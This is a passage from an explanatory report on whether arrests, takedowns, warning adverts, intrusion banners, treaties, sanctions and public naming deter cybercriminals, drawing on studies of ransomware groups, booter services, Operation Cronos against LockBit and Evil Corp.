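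Total spam volume is a poor measure of what Levashov's arrest achieved, because the Necurs botnet had nearly stopped sending spam shortly before. Kaspersky Lab (2017) counted more than 35 million fraudulent messages from Necurs in December 2016 and only about 7,000 in March 2017. Necurs's return in April would have raised the total whether or not it was serving Levashov's old customers.

An American judge sentenced Levashov in July 2021 to the 33 months he had already spent in custody. Prosecutors had asked for 12 to 14.5 years, but the judge considered him "not in a position to offend again", according to The Record's *Kelihos botnet creator sentenced to time served*. If the judge was right, the arrest ended Levashov's career as a spammer, and a longer sentence would have prevented little more spam.

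### What ransomware groups did after police intervened

Ransomware groups list many of their victims on leak pages, so researchers can follow the groups before and after an arrest. In *What To Do Against Ransomware?*, Meurs, Hoheisel and colleagues (2024) studied 12,250 victims listed by 134 groups between December 2019 and 4 March 2024. To find interventions against these groups, they ran 670 web searches, one for each combination of group and intervention type, and checked the results against other lists and interviews with 13 police officers, prosecutors and security experts.

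They found 29 interventions. Besides arrests, these included takedowns of leak pages, sanctions, frozen cryptocurrency and the release of decryptors, which unlock victims' files without a ransom. Some were not carried out by police, such as the takedown of the Trigona group's leak page by Ukrainian activists. The researchers counted a group as continuing if it listed new victims after an intervention, unless it had taken a new name. They counted it as having stopped if it listed none.

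| Intervention | Cases | Continued | Stopped | Rebranded | Had already stopped | Had already rebranded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrest only | 7 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Arrest and takedown | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Arrest, takedown and decryptor | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Takedown only | 4 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Takedown and decryptor | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Decryptor only | 6 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
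| Sanction | 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Frozen cryptocurrency | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| All interventions | 29 | 8 | 7 | 2 | 4 | 8 |

Twelve of the 29 interventions came too late, after the group had stopped or changed its name. In the other 17 cases, eight groups continued, seven stopped and two rebranded. Arrests alone did poorly. Of the seven interventions that consisted only of arrests, four came after the group had rebranded, two groups carried on, and only one stopped. Both groups that faced an arrest combined with a takedown stopped.

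The count of seven stops looks too high. Meurs and colleagues list the dates of each intervention and of each group's last victim, and these suggest that two of the stops were the same group, Egregor. Police arrested some of its affiliates on 10 February 2021, the day it listed its last victim, and took down its site six days later. Another stop appears to be DarkSide, which they list as having rebranded as BlackMatter, and which may have taken down its own leak page. One more stop is counted as following a sanction, but every sanction in the list came after the group's last victim.

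With these corrections, 15 interventions came in time. Eight groups continued, three rebranded and four stopped, so about a quarter stopped rather than the "nearly half" in the paper's abstract. All four that stopped (Egregor, NetWalker, Ragnar Locker and Hive) faced both arrests and a takedown. The corrected figures weaken the case for interventions in general but strengthen it for combining arrests with a takedown. They also undermine the paper's suggestion that taking down leak pages is cost-effective by itself, because that suggestion rests on Egregor and DarkSide.

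Some groups would have stopped without outside pressure. To test whether interventions made a difference, the researchers compared the share that stopped with a baseline of zero, which assumes that none would have. Yet they cite an estimate that the average ransomware strain lasted only 70 days in 2022. A fair test would compare each group with others of similar size and age that police left alone.

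Chance is still unlikely to explain all four stops. Police tend to pursue groups with many victims, and the leak pages of groups that faced arrests stayed up for 636 days on average. If groups like these closed at random, about one in twenty would close in any given month. All four listed their last victim within a week of a police operation. But the timing partly reflects how the study measures success, because a group cannot list victims on a page that police have seized, though it may still be attacking under another name. Hive's software, for instance, reappeared nine months later with a group called Hunters International, which Hive's operators said had bought it.

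The effect of an arrest seems to depend on the person's role, though not consistently. Six of the experts whom Meurs and colleagues interviewed thought that arrests had a significant effect, four said it depended on the person's role, and three saw no effect or did not know. In June 2021, police arrested six people who allegedly laundered money for the Cl0p group, which had listed 66 victims before the arrests and listed 464 afterwards. LockBit also carried on after the arrest of an affiliate in June 2023. Both cases fit the idea that groups can easily replace launderers and affiliates. But Egregor closed after losing affiliates, perhaps because the remaining members were frightened or because of the takedown six days later.

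According to the paper's abstract, groups that continued also had fewer victims after an intervention. The number fell in six of the nine cases compared and rose in three, and the difference was not statistically significant. The comparison also uses totals for periods of very different lengths. LockBit listed 1,574 victims before the large international operation against it on 20 February 2024 and 19 afterwards, but the data end 13 days later. Its daily rate fell substantially, from about 2.7 victims in the eight months before the operation to about 1.5 in those 13 days, but two weeks is too short to tell whether the drop lasted.

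Arrests also came late, on average 399 days after a group's first listed victim, compared with 197 days for takedowns. By the time of the arrests, many groups had changed their names. A late arrest can still remove someone who is attacking under a new name, but the study would not measure that benefit because it tracks group names rather than people.

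## Deterring attackers with the threat of punishment

An arrest can also deter people the police never catch, if it makes them fear the same treatment. When there are many offenders and few arrests, this could matter more than removing any one person. But attacks have rarely fallen for long after news of arrests and prison sentences. Warnings to young people who are about to buy their first attack seem to have worked better.

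### Weighing the gain against the punishment

In 1968 the economist Gary Becker proposed that criminals decide much as people do in other economic matters, by comparing what they would gain from an offence with what it could cost them. Howell, Maimon and colleagues (2017), in *System Trespasser Behavior after Exposure to Warning Messages*, credit Becker with helping to revive the study of deterrence, which scholars had nearly given up. In its simplest form, the model predicts that someone will commit an offence if

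G > C + p × F

Here G is the gain from the offence, C is the cost of carrying it out, and p is the probability of punishment. F is the penalty, measured as the amount the offender would pay to avoid it.

The probability of punishment, p, is small for computer crime. Third Way, an American think tank, estimated in 2018 that 3 in 1,000 malicious cyber incidents in the United States led to an arrest. Its paper *To Catch a Hacker* urged the government to pursue attackers more and blame victims less.

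Newer British figures suggest a similar rate. According to a government answer to Parliament, republished on the website Parallel Parliament, 992 offences under the Computer Misuse Act reached a first court hearing between April 2020 and March 2025, or about 200 a year. Action Fraud, the national reporting centre, recorded 62,151 computer misuse offences in one recent year, so roughly 3 offences reach court for every 1,000 that victims report. This is a rough estimate, because one defendant may face several charges and many victims never report the crime.

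The rate is unlikely to rise soon. In England and Wales, fraud and computer misuse offences grew by 88 per cent over five years, while police staffing for cyber and economic crime grew by 31 per cent, according to IT Brief UK's *Cyber crime surges faster than police staffing in England* (2026).

Suppose a ransomware affiliate expects an attack to bring in $50,000, spends $5,000 on it and would pay $2 million to stay out of prison. If 3 attacks in 1,000 lead to punishment, the expected penalty is 0.003 × $2,000,000 = $6,000. Total costs are then $11,000, well below the $50,000 expected from the attack, so the affiliate goes ahead. To deter the attack, the authorities would have to raise the probability of punishment from 0.3 per cent to more than 2.25 per cent, or make the penalty more than seven and a half times as severe.

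Suppose a teenager wants to knock an opponent out of an online game. The attack is worth $5 to the teenager and uses up $1 of a booter subscription, but a visit from the police would feel as bad as losing $2,000. At the same odds, the expected penalty is $6, so the attack isn't worth it. But a teenager who thinks booters are legal puts p at zero and attacks. All these figures are invented except p, which is probably too high for the teenager because police rarely investigate a five-minute attack on a gamer.

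A rate per incident also understates the risk to people who attack often. If each attack carried an independent 0.3 per cent chance of arrest, the chance of at least one arrest would be 26 per cent after 100 attacks and 78 per cent after 500. But the risk stays close to zero for someone who lives in a safe haven and never travels, however many attacks they carry out.

In the model, doubling the probability of punishment has the same effect as doubling the penalty, but real offenders seem to respond more to the probability. *Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) cites a long history of research in which harsh sentences did little to deter crime, and a study of online drug markets whose revenue appeared to rise after prominent sentences. Long sentences may deter so little because they mostly add years in the distant future, which people who act on impulse tend to ignore.

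Offenders can respond only to the risk they perceive, which may differ from the real one. A follow-up study, *Influence, infrastructure, and recentering cybercrime policing* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2021), drew on interviews with nine booter operators and a search of about 1.8 million messages from booter chat channels. Operators outside the United States and Europe felt fairly safe from arrest. Customers and small operators thought the police had more important people to chase, and they were mostly right. Operators also assumed that anyone caught had made a mistake they would avoid. Operators who assume this would learn from someone else's arrest to be careful, but not that they are likely to be next.

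### Booter attacks after arrests, sentences and takedowns

Collier and colleagues' first study is the most thorough test of whether such events reduce attacks. It covers five years of attacks, from 2014 to 2019, which the researchers counted with decoy machines. They also used the running totals that about 150 booters published on their websites from November 2017. Operators could have invented these totals, but the researchers concluded that faking such realistic numbers would have taken considerable statistical skill. Both sources showed large drops at the same times.

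The researchers then fitted a statistical model to the weekly number of attacks between June 2016 and April 2019. The model predicted each week's attacks from the long-term trend, the month and the date of Easter, because attacks increase during school holidays. Attacks fell significantly below the prediction five times, and each time the researchers found a matching police action, court case or market closure.

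| Event | Fall in attacks worldwide | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| HackForums closes its booter market, October 2016 | 30% | 13 weeks |
| Sentencing of a vDOS defendant, December 2017 | 24% | 3 weeks |
| Webstresser takedown and arrests, April 2018 | 21% | 3 weeks |
| Sentencing of a Mirai author, October 2018 | 40% | 8 weeks |
| FBI seizures and arrests, December 2018 | 32% | 10 weeks |

Some of the matches could be coincidences, because the researchers started from the drops and then looked for causes. Their timeline has a dozen events in less than three years, so a drop would usually have one nearby. The other seven events had no significant drop of their own.

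The drops after the two court cases are the most likely to be coincidences. If fear of punishment had caused these drops, harsher sentences should have had larger effects. Yet the largest drop in the table came after an American court gave one of the creators of the Mirai botnet six months of home confinement, community service and an order to pay $8.6 million. There was no significant drop after a British court sentenced the operator of the Titaniumstresser booter to 24 months in custody.

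Any deterrent effect should also have been strongest in the country where the case took place. The researchers could check this roughly because gaming services usually match players within a country, so most attackers live in the same country as their victims. A British court sentenced the vDOS defendant, who had worked with another booter, but attacks fell less in Britain (20 per cent) than in France (30 per cent) or Russia (37 per cent). In the follow-up, Collier and colleagues suggest that large booters happened to be offline for other reasons at the time. They found no discussion of sentences in the chat channels.

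Arrests alone did no better. The follow-up counted 45 arrests in five campaigns, and attacks did not change measurably after three of them, which accounted for 38 of the arrests. The other seven arrests accompanied the takedown of Webstresser and the FBI's seizures, so any drop in attacks could have come from those actions as well as from fear of arrest.

Webstresser was the largest booter when police took it down, and smaller booters resold its attacks. Customers therefore lost several suppliers at once, which could easily explain a three-week drop in attacks. But attacks on the Netherlands, whose police had led the operation, more than doubled for about four weeks, presumably in revenge.

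The longest drop in attacks followed a phone call in October 2016, when an FBI agent warned the owner of HackForums, a large hacking forum, about the legal consequences of letting booters advertise there. The owner closed that section, customers lost the main place to find and compare booters, and British attacks fell by almost half for 15 weeks. The closure cut off customers' supply, but the only person the FBI clearly deterred was the forum's owner, who had a large lawful business to protect and whom the agent could reach by phone.

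The December 2018 operation probably reduced attacks both by cutting the supply of booters and by scaring off some customers. The FBI seized 15 domains, took seven working booters offline and arrested three operators. Two of the three largest booters closed. Attacks began to grow again in March, when one of the seized booters returned under a similar name, which suggests that they had fallen mainly because of the lost supply. But new booters had appeared within a month of the operation without adding many attacks, so some customers had perhaps lost interest or been put off by the police notice on the seized sites.

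Several of the people who kept the booters' servers running also quit after the operation, and one told the researchers that such tedious work was no longer worth the risk. Few people in the trade could do this work, and many booters resold attacks from the same servers, so each departure affected several sites. The resignations fit the model well, since a small increase in p is enough to deter someone for whom the work is barely worthwhile.

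The size and duration of the effect are less clear. From March 2019 the booters' own totals kept growing while the decoy machines recorded little growth, probably because booters were moving to botnets, whose attacks the decoys cannot detect. Another research team measured internet traffic and found a smaller drop after the same operation, though Collier and colleagues think the team's data covered too short a period to account for seasonal changes.

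Attacks in Russia could help separate the effect of fear from the effect of lost supply, because Russians had little reason to fear the FBI. But the 2019 paper contradicts itself about what happened there. Its estimates show that attacks in Russia fell by a third after the December operation, while its discussion reports no significant drop.

### Adverts and warning letters

The best evidence of deterrence comes from a British advertising campaign that did not shut down any booters. From late December 2017 to June 2018, the National Crime Agency paid Google to show a warning to people aged 16 to 24 in Britain who searched for booters. The advert said that booting was illegal, and it linked to articles on gaming websites. Psychologists helped design the campaign, which cost only a few thousand pounds.

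Collier and colleagues measured the campaign's effect by comparing Britain with the United States, where nobody saw the adverts. They set attacks in both countries to 100 in June 2016 and fitted trend lines to each series. During 2017 the slope was 3.2 for Britain and 5.3 for the United States. During the campaign the American slope rose to 6.8, while the British one fell to −0.1. British attacks stayed flat until August, two months after the adverts ended, and then started growing again.

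Lost supply is an unlikely explanation, because British customers could still use the same booters as Americans. The comparison is not an experiment, however, and the British trend could have flattened for other reasons. The adverts started within days of the vDOS sentencing in Britain, which may also have had some influence there. Still, seven or eight months is longer than any of the drops after arrests or takedowns, and the pattern makes sense. The adverts reached people searching for a booter, most of them probably newcomers. Most customers buy only a few attacks before they stop, so the trade depends on a steady flow of newcomers. Fewer of them would halt growth without a sudden drop.

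The researchers argue that the adverts worked by challenging a common belief among customers that booting is harmless and practically legal, rather than by changing how people calculate risk, so they do not regard this as deterrence in the usual sense. Counts of attacks cannot distinguish these explanations, because someone who learns that booting is a crime may stop out of fear of the police or because they do not want to be a criminal. But fear clearly mattered to one former operator, who had quit after an email from American police. The operator told the researchers that it "scares you" to learn that someone is watching, especially at a young age, and that many people would treat such a message as a second chance.

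Police have since sent warnings on a far larger scale. In a week of action that began on 13 April 2026, authorities in 21 countries sent more than 75,000 emails and letters to people they had identified as booter customers, according to The Brussels Times' *Europol-backed crackdown on DDoS-for-hire users targets 75,000 in global bust* (2026). The authorities also made four arrests and took down 53 domains. They had seized booter databases containing more than three million user accounts, which Europol's specialists helped national police use. In what Europol calls a prevention phase, authorities are also placing search adverts, having booter pages removed from search results and posting warnings on the blockchains that customers use for payment.

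A personal letter should deter people more than news of a stranger's arrest, because it proves to recipients that police know something about them. The police figures count only the warnings, so we can't tell from them whether the letters reduced attacks. The authorities sent almost 19,000 warnings for every arrest. Letters are therefore an easy way to raise the perceived risk, but the effect may fade if recipients notice how rarely police follow up.

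The effect of the letters will also be hard to separate from that of the seizures in the same week. Vu and colleagues had the same problem with the fake booter sites.

### The Convention on Cybercrime

Domestic law can do little to an attacker abroad. The 2001 Convention on Cybercrime commits its members to outlaw attacks on computers and to help one another investigate them. If the risk of being caught deters attackers, joining the treaty should make a country less of a target.

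*Cybercrime Deterrence and International Legislation* (Hui, Kim and Wang, 2017) tested this with denial-of-service attacks recorded in 106 countries on 177 days between 2004 and 2008. Twenty-three of the countries had joined the treaty, 12 of them with reservations, which exempt a country from particular obligations. The study compared the number of victims in countries that enforced the treaty with the number elsewhere, adjusting for other information about each country.

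Enforcement reduced attacks by an average of 11.8 per cent, according to a summary by HKUST (2017), the Hong Kong university where Hui works. The reduction was as large as 68.7 per cent in countries that enforced the whole treaty, and the researchers calculated that enforcement could have spared 96 victims per country per day. Attacks did not decline in countries that enforced the treaty with reservations.

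Attacks were more frequent on countries that had made one particular reservation, declining to preserve stored computer data for foreign investigators. Without that data, police often cannot trace an attack across a border, so such a country may have strict laws but little chance of applying them to a foreigner. This pattern of attacks is what one would expect if attackers care more about the probability of punishment than its severity. At least some attackers paid attention to the law, since the paper's appendix quotes a hacking forum where users in 2008 advised one another to learn it and use it to their advantage.

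The study counted victims in each country, so the 11.8 per cent reduction does not mean that attacks fell by that much worldwide. Attackers can choose victims in other countries instead. The number of victims rose in countries that did not enforce the treaty, which the researchers attribute partly to displacement. They concluded that if only some countries enforce the treaty, its overall deterrent effect is "ambiguous at best".

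An earlier working paper, Wang and Kim's *Cyber Attacks* (2009), offers some evidence that attackers also gave up. It studied 62 countries between 2003 and 2007 and estimated that joining the treaty reduced the attacks originating in a country by 16 to 25 per cent. But attackers often use hijacked computers, so fewer attacks from a country may only mean that its computers had become harder to hijack.

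That possibility is a problem for both studies. Governments choose whether to join a treaty, and those that joined may have been improving their computer security at the same time. Countries that joined with reservations showed no effect, which is evidence against this explanation, though they may have differed in other ways too.

### Warning intruders inside a computer

Experiments avoid this problem because researchers can randomly choose who receives a threat. Maimon, Alper and colleagues (2014), in *Restrictive Deterrent Effects of a Warning Banner in an Attacked Computer System*, set up decoy computers that let intruders in after a certain number of password guesses. Some of the computers then displayed a banner warning that unauthorised use could lead to criminal penalties, and that the system's owners were monitoring all activity and might pass evidence to the police.

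The researchers ran the experiment twice, first with 86 computers and 1,058 intrusions, then with 502 computers and 3,768 intrusions. Intruders' visits were shorter with the banner, but it did not make them leave at once, and they came back just as often.

Later experiments added little support. *The effect of a surveillance banner in an attacked computer system* (Wilson, Maimon and colleagues, 2015) tested a shorter message that mentioned only surveillance. On the 660 computers that intruders entered, the banner made them less likely to type commands during their first visit, but only if that visit was long. Wilson and colleagues call this "modest support" for deterrence.

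CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website that rates crime prevention programmes, reviewed both papers and a third, *Illegal Roaming and File Manipulation on Target Computers* (Testa and colleagues, 2017). It found that the banners had no significant effect except to shorten visits, and rated them "Ineffective". The third paper may not be an independent test. It covers 502 computers, the same number as Maimon's second experiment, and could well be a new analysis of that experiment.

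In one experiment, threats seem to have backfired. Researchers placed 295 decoy computers on a Chinese university's network and showed intruders a moral appeal, a legal threat, a vague threat or no message. A first analysis by Hattie Jones in 2014 found that intruders typed fewer commands after the moral appeal and more after either threat. Howell and colleagues later used the same data to test whether threatened intruders were quicker to check who else was logged in, which would suggest they were nervous, and found no significant difference. They point out that some intruders may not have been able to read the messages.

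Banners are a hard test for deterrence because intruders see them only after breaking in, and people who fear the law may never get that far. The decoys in several of the experiments required at least 150 password guesses, so many of the intruders may have been using automated tools such as simple scripts, which, unlike a modern language model, cannot read a warning.

The shorter visits are an example of what criminologists call restrictive deterrence, in which offenders keep offending but change their behaviour to lower the risk. This can help victims, as when a ransomware group tells its affiliates not to attack hospitals. It can also make offenders harder to catch. Howell and colleagues cite research in which spammers took extra precautions when they thought someone might expose them.

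### Casual customers and professionals

Threats seem to work best on young people who want to try a booter and live where police might plausibly visit them. They gain little from an attack, not even respect, since people in booter chat channels themselves mock booting as something for children. A search advert or a letter may be enough to change their minds.

The same threats deter people in other countries much less. In 2018 a booter user wrote in a chat channel that the FBI "has no control over France", and when the FBI acted that December, attacks in France did not fall measurably. The researchers attribute this to French customers having their own booters and reading less English-language news.

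The studies that found a reduction in attacks all concerned denial-of-service attacks, and the clearest effect was on beginners. A ransomware affiliate who lives in a safe haven and makes tens of thousands of dollars from an attack has little reason to heed a warning that works on a 16-year-old. To deter such a person, police would at least have to show that they know the affiliate's identity.

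## Identifying attackers and naming them in public

Police often know who an attacker is long before they can make an arrest, and they may never make one if the attacker stays in a safe haven. But they can still publish the attacker's name. American and British authorities have named several leaders of Russian ransomware groups, usually while imposing sanctions that make it illegal to pay them. Exposure helped drive partners and paying victims away from LockBit, once the largest of these groups. It did less to reduce ransomware as a whole, because rival groups took on some of LockBit's partners.

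### From a machine to a name

Attribution usually starts with a machine, then moves to an online identity, a person and sometimes a sponsor, such as a government. Each step needs different evidence.

Investigators begin with technical traces. Attackers reuse servers, internet addresses and software, so traces from one attack may match those from another. But criminals also share and steal tools. In September 2022 someone leaked the program that LockBit's affiliates used to create their ransomware, and outsiders began using it too, according to Gray, Manatova and colleagues in *From Lamborghinis to Ladas*. After that, finding LockBit's software on a computer did not prove that LockBit was involved.

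Payments can connect attacks to an online identity. Anyone can look up a Bitcoin transaction, but it shows addresses, not names. If one transaction spends money from several addresses, the same person or group probably controls them all, because spending from each address requires its own secret key. Gray and colleagues used this rule to look for more LockBit addresses. They also traced an affiliate who used the name Christopher to several cryptocurrency exchanges, including one that received about $99,000. Many exchanges check their customers' identities, so an account there may lead police to a passport or a bank account.

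Most of the evidence that connects an online identity to a person comes from the person's life outside the attack. People keep old email addresses, reuse nicknames and boast. Krebs on Security (2024) recounts how it followed the many pseudonyms and contact details that "Wazawaka" left on criminal forums and identified him as Mikhail Matveev, from the Russian town of Abaza. Matveev was later charged as a LockBit affiliate. Affiliates who fell out with their operators have also helped by leaking ransomware groups' internal information.

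Evidence of a sponsor is even less likely to turn up on a victim's computer. Recorded Future's *Dark Covenant 3.0* relies on leaked messages in which criminal leaders and go-betweens for Russian intelligence coordinated specific tasks. An AI attacker with no person behind it would leave technical traces, but there would be no old email account or resentful partner to expose it.

Thomas Rid and Ben Buchanan give the main scholarly account of how investigators identify attackers in *Attributing Cyber Attacks* (2015). They argue that attribution is a matter of degree, rather than a problem that is either solved or not. Investigators reduce their uncertainty by asking how the attack worked, what kind of operation it belonged to, and who was responsible and why. Technical specialists can answer much of the first question, but the last requires knowledge of politics and often secret intelligence.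 Rid and Buchanan also argue that how well a government can do this depends on its skill, its resources and how much it has at stake.

Jon Lindsay argues in *Tipping the Scales* (2015) that attribution can get easier as the stakes rise. Governments spend more on investigating a serious attack, and the attack takes more preparation, which gives the attacker more chances to make a mistake. He uses a formal model to explain why there are many anonymous attacks on targets of little value and few on valuable ones. If he is right, the tiny share of incidents that lead to an arrest understates the attacker's risk in carrying out a very damaging one.

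A recent case partly supports Lindsay. The hacking group ShinyHunters broke into the FBI's recruitment website in late September 2026 and threatened to publish employees' files. The FBI then moved unusually fast against anyone who had been in contact with the group, according to *Feds Suspect Ransom Negotiator Ran ShinyHunters Extortion Site* (Krebs, 2026). By 3 October the group's leader, "Rey", was in custody in Jordan and reportedly cooperating with the FBI. But Rey's identity had been public since 2025, so the higher stakes sped up the arrest but did not lead to the identification.

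### Operation Cronos

Trend Micro attributes between a quarter and a third of ransomware attacks in 2023 to LockBit. LockBit succeeded partly because it let affiliates collect the ransom themselves and pass on 20 per cent, whereas in most groups the operators collect the money and pay the affiliates. LockBit protected its share by withholding the decryption tool until the affiliate had paid.

LockBit's administrator, known as LockBitSupp, enjoyed attention. After an attack on a major American fuel pipeline in 2021, other ransomware groups became more discreet, but LockBitSupp kept giving interviews and later paid people $1,000 to get tattoos of the LockBit logo. The security researcher Jon DiMaggio spent two years inside the group's chats, according to El Español's *Dos años infiltrado en el mayor grupo de ransomware* (2026). He posed as a young man looking for work. The group turned him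 down but let him stay in the chat, and LockBitSupp kept talking to him even after learning who he was.

On 19 February 2024, police from ten countries took over much of LockBit's infrastructure in an operation called Cronos. They had broken into its systems, perhaps through a software flaw. SOCRadar's *International Authorities Strike Blow Against LockBit Ransomware* describes the flaw, which would have let the FBI run its own commands there. "We have hacked the hackers," the head of Britain's National Crime Agency said in The Christian Science Monitor's *LockBit locked out*. CyberScoop reported that the police took the leak page, the administrative panel and servers for files, communications and affiliates. Gray and colleagues count 34 servers, 14,000 accounts, 200 cryptocurrency accounts, about 1,000 decryption keys and two arrests.

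Police then kept the leak page running and used it against the group, announcing upcoming disclosures and publishing LockBit's own data. Affiliates who tried to log in found a message from the police, who said they had LockBit's source code, its chats and "details of the victims you have attacked", as quoted in SC Media's *LockBit gang hobbled by international takedown*. Police exposed nearly 200 affiliates on the page, according to SC Media's *Operation Cronos dismantled LockBit ransomware group by undermining affiliate trust* (2026). They also revealed that LockBit had broken its promises to keep affiliates anonymous and to delete stolen data.

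On 7 May police used the page to name LockBitSupp as Dmitry Khoroshev, a Russian. Authorities imposed sanctions on him, and there was a $10 million reward for his capture. According to The Record, the American indictment alleges that he received at least $100 million from ransoms, and he is the sixth LockBit member to face charges.

People outside the police could find the name too. An anonymous tip had given DiMaggio an email address that led to Khoroshev, according to bdtechtube's *How a cybersecurity researcher befriended, then doxed, the leader of LockBit* (2025), but DiMaggio was not yet certain when police made their announcement. Days later, Krebs on Security (2024) connected Khoroshev to an older forum identity, "NeroWolfe". The email address behind many of NeroWolfe's accounts was also used to open an account in Khoroshev's full name in 2011, years before LockBit existed.

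### LockBit's decline and attempted returns

For *A Longitudinal Analysis of LockBit 3.0's Extortion Lifecycle*, Pa Pa, Sekine and colleagues (2025) checked LockBit's leak page every six hours from June 2023 to December 2024 and recorded 1,856 victims. They followed the page for much longer after the seizure than Meurs and colleagues did.

LockBit's leak page was back on 24 February, five days after the seizure, at seven addresses instead of nine. On 10 May, three days after police named Khoroshev, the group posted a burst of new and previously listed victims. Gray and colleagues add that LockBit also copied material from other groups, so the number of listings overstated its remaining activity.

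The lasting decline came later in 2024. New listings levelled off after arrests in August and fell sharply after 1 October, the date Pa Pa and colleagues give for the arrest of four affiliates. Judging by the National Crime Agency's *Further members of Evil Corp cyber crime group exposed* (2024), these appear to be the same arrests that British, French and Spanish police made in August. Authorities publicised them at the start of October and named another LockBit affiliate. If the arrests are the same, the steepest fall followed the publicity rather than the arrests.

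Victims also seem to have paid later after the seizure. LockBit gives each victim a deadline before it publishes their data, and a victim whose name disappears from the page before then has probably paid. Before the seizure, many names disappeared more than ten days before the deadline. Afterwards, nearly all the disappearances came in the last five days, which Pa Pa and colleagues take as a sign that LockBit's threats had lost credibility. Some of these victims may instead have needed time to check whether sanctions allowed them to pay.

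In December 2024 LockBit launched version 4.0 and opened a simplified panel, the website where affiliates create ransomware and negotiate with victims. Anyone could join for $777, and its advertisement promised a Lamborghini. On 7 May 2025, exactly a year after the unmasking, an unknown hacker broke into the panel and published its database.

Gray and colleagues analysed this database, which covers a little over four months. Only 18 victims paid, about $2.5 million in total, and one victim paid roughly $2 million of that. The researchers put the share of attacked organisations that paid at 11.5 per cent, down from 54 per cent before the seizure, based on police figures for 2022 to 2024.

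The new rate appears to come from dividing the 18 payments by 156 pieces of ransomware aimed at companies. After the researchers removed tests and duplicate companies, 118 victims remained, of whom about 15 per cent paid. Among the 81 victims who entered negotiations, 22 per cent paid, so the fall is large by any of these counts.

Law enforcement probably caused only part of it. The cheap panel may have attracted less skilled affiliates than before, and Google Cloud reports that ransom payments were becoming smaller and less common across the ransomware business. The effect of naming Khoroshev also can't be separated from that of the seizure three months earlier.

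LockBit has survived, mostly as a minor group. Cisco Talos ranked it first among ransomware groups in 2024 but 35th in 2025. RansomLook's *Lockbit5* listed the leak page for version 5 as online on 22 August 2026, with 18 posts in the previous 30 days and 336 in all.

LockBit still has bursts of activity. In June 2026 it posted 26 victims in one week and 33 in the next, according to IntelFusions' *LockBit leads a four-fold jump in Dutch leak-site listings* (2026). Before the 2024 seizure, it had averaged about 19 a week. From early August to early September, the weekly count fell back to between four and ten. These are the group's own claims, and it has padded its victim list before.

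### How a published name costs a group money

Being named in public can hurt a ransomware group even if its members never go to prison. *UK's Ransomware Sanctions* (MacColl, 2025) describes how this is supposed to work. It summarises a workshop of 35 British, American and Canadian experts held by the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank. The participants included officials, police officers, lawyers and people who arrange ransom payments for victims.

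Affiliates have to trust the group with information that could send them to prison. Once police have seized a group's records and named its leader, affiliates have to wonder what else the police know and whether the leader might cooperate. Gallo and colleagues' market experiment suggests that bad experiences damage trust more than false ratings do, and the message on LockBit's login page gave affiliates direct evidence that the group could not protect them.

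Sanctions create a legal risk for victims, because anyone who pays a ransom must make reasonable efforts to find out whether any of the money may reach a sanctioned person. An affiliate usually keeps 80 per cent of the ransom and passes 20 per cent to the operators, so one sanctioned leader can make the whole group "unpayable". MacColl cites figures from Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, showing that payments to LockBit fell by 79 per cent in the second half of 2024.

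The group's brand also loses value. Victims pay because they trust the group to unlock their files and delete the stolen data, and a well-known name makes them more likely to trust it. Police undermined that trust by showing that LockBit had kept data it promised to delete. RUSI, reporting on a later meeting about cyber sanctions, describes the aim as making criminals' brands toxic, so that affiliates leave and groups have to keep changing their names.

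A group cannot easily compensate affiliates for a lower payment rate by offering them a larger share. An affiliate's expected income from each victim is the probability that the victim pays, times the ransom, times the affiliate's share. With a $100,000 ransom and an 80% share, an affiliate would expect 0.54 × $100,000 × 0.8 = $43,200 at the old payment rate and 0.115 × $100,000 × 0.8 = $9,200 at the new one. Even if LockBit gave up its commission, the affiliate would expect only $11,500 and would do better with a group whose victims paid more often.

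In Becker's model, this reduces G, the gain from an attack, so it can deter people who are certain police will never catch them, which the threat of prison cannot do.

Checking whether a ransom would reach a sanctioned person is often guesswork, because governments sanction individuals and victims deal with a nickname in a chat window. The firms that handle payments compare cryptocurrency addresses, internet addresses, chat accounts, software and phrasing with what they know about sanctioned people. One participant in RUSI's workshop compared the final judgement to "rolling the dice". Another had refused to make a payment that looked likely to reach a sanctioned person, but the client found another firm that would make it.

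At the time of the workshop, no authority had punished anyone for such a payment. Participants still described fear of the authorities, and thought the checks slowed victims down and made them think harder about paying. Governments could have made the check easier by imposing sanctions on a type of ransomware instead, but they avoided this partly because it would leave its victims with no legal way to pay.

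The participants broadly agreed that sanctions had increased distrust among criminals and made it harder for some to collect ransoms. But some of the participants impose sanctions or make a living from sanctions checks, and they admitted they could not separate the effect of sanctions from that of arrests, takedowns and quarrels among criminals.

Some of the mistrust has other causes. According to SOCRadar, a large criminal forum banned LockBitSupp for a breach of trust around the time of the seizure. Recorded Future sees growing paranoia among ransomware operators and attributes divisions in the Russian underground to mistrust between criminals and pressure from the Russian state.

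Mistrust can also make things worse for victims. Some participants thought mistrust had helped split the large groups into smaller ones and lone attackers. These attackers have less of a reputation to protect and no operator to restrain them, so they may extort more aggressively and be less likely to provide a working decryption tool.

### Evil Corp

The Russian group Evil Corp had more time than LockBit to adapt to sanctions. It began as a family financial-crime business in Moscow and became a cybercrime group in 2014. It developed the BitPaymer ransomware and Dridex, a program it used against banks. Its leader, Maksim Yakubets, was the son-in-law of Eduard Benderskiy, a former high-ranking official of the FSB, Russia's security service. According to the National Crime Agency, Russian intelligence tasked the group with spying on and hacking NATO countries before 2019.

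In December 2019 the United States charged Yakubets and an administrator and imposed sanctions on them and several other members. Benderskiy arranged security for the senior members and used his influence to keep the Russian authorities away from them, so they had little reason to fear arrest at home. But the National Crime Agency says the sanctions made it harder for the group to get ransoms. Many members abandoned their online accounts and restricted their movements, and the group switched from attacking many targets to attacking a few rich ones.

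Sanctions can stop a victim from paying Evil Corp only if the victim knows that the demand comes from Evil Corp. Some members developed new ransomware under a series of names, including WastedLocker, Hades, PhoenixLocker, PayloadBIN and Macaw. Others used software from other groups, such as LockBit. One participant in RUSI's workshop said they became affiliates to escape the extra scrutiny, but it is unclear how much income the sanctions cost them.

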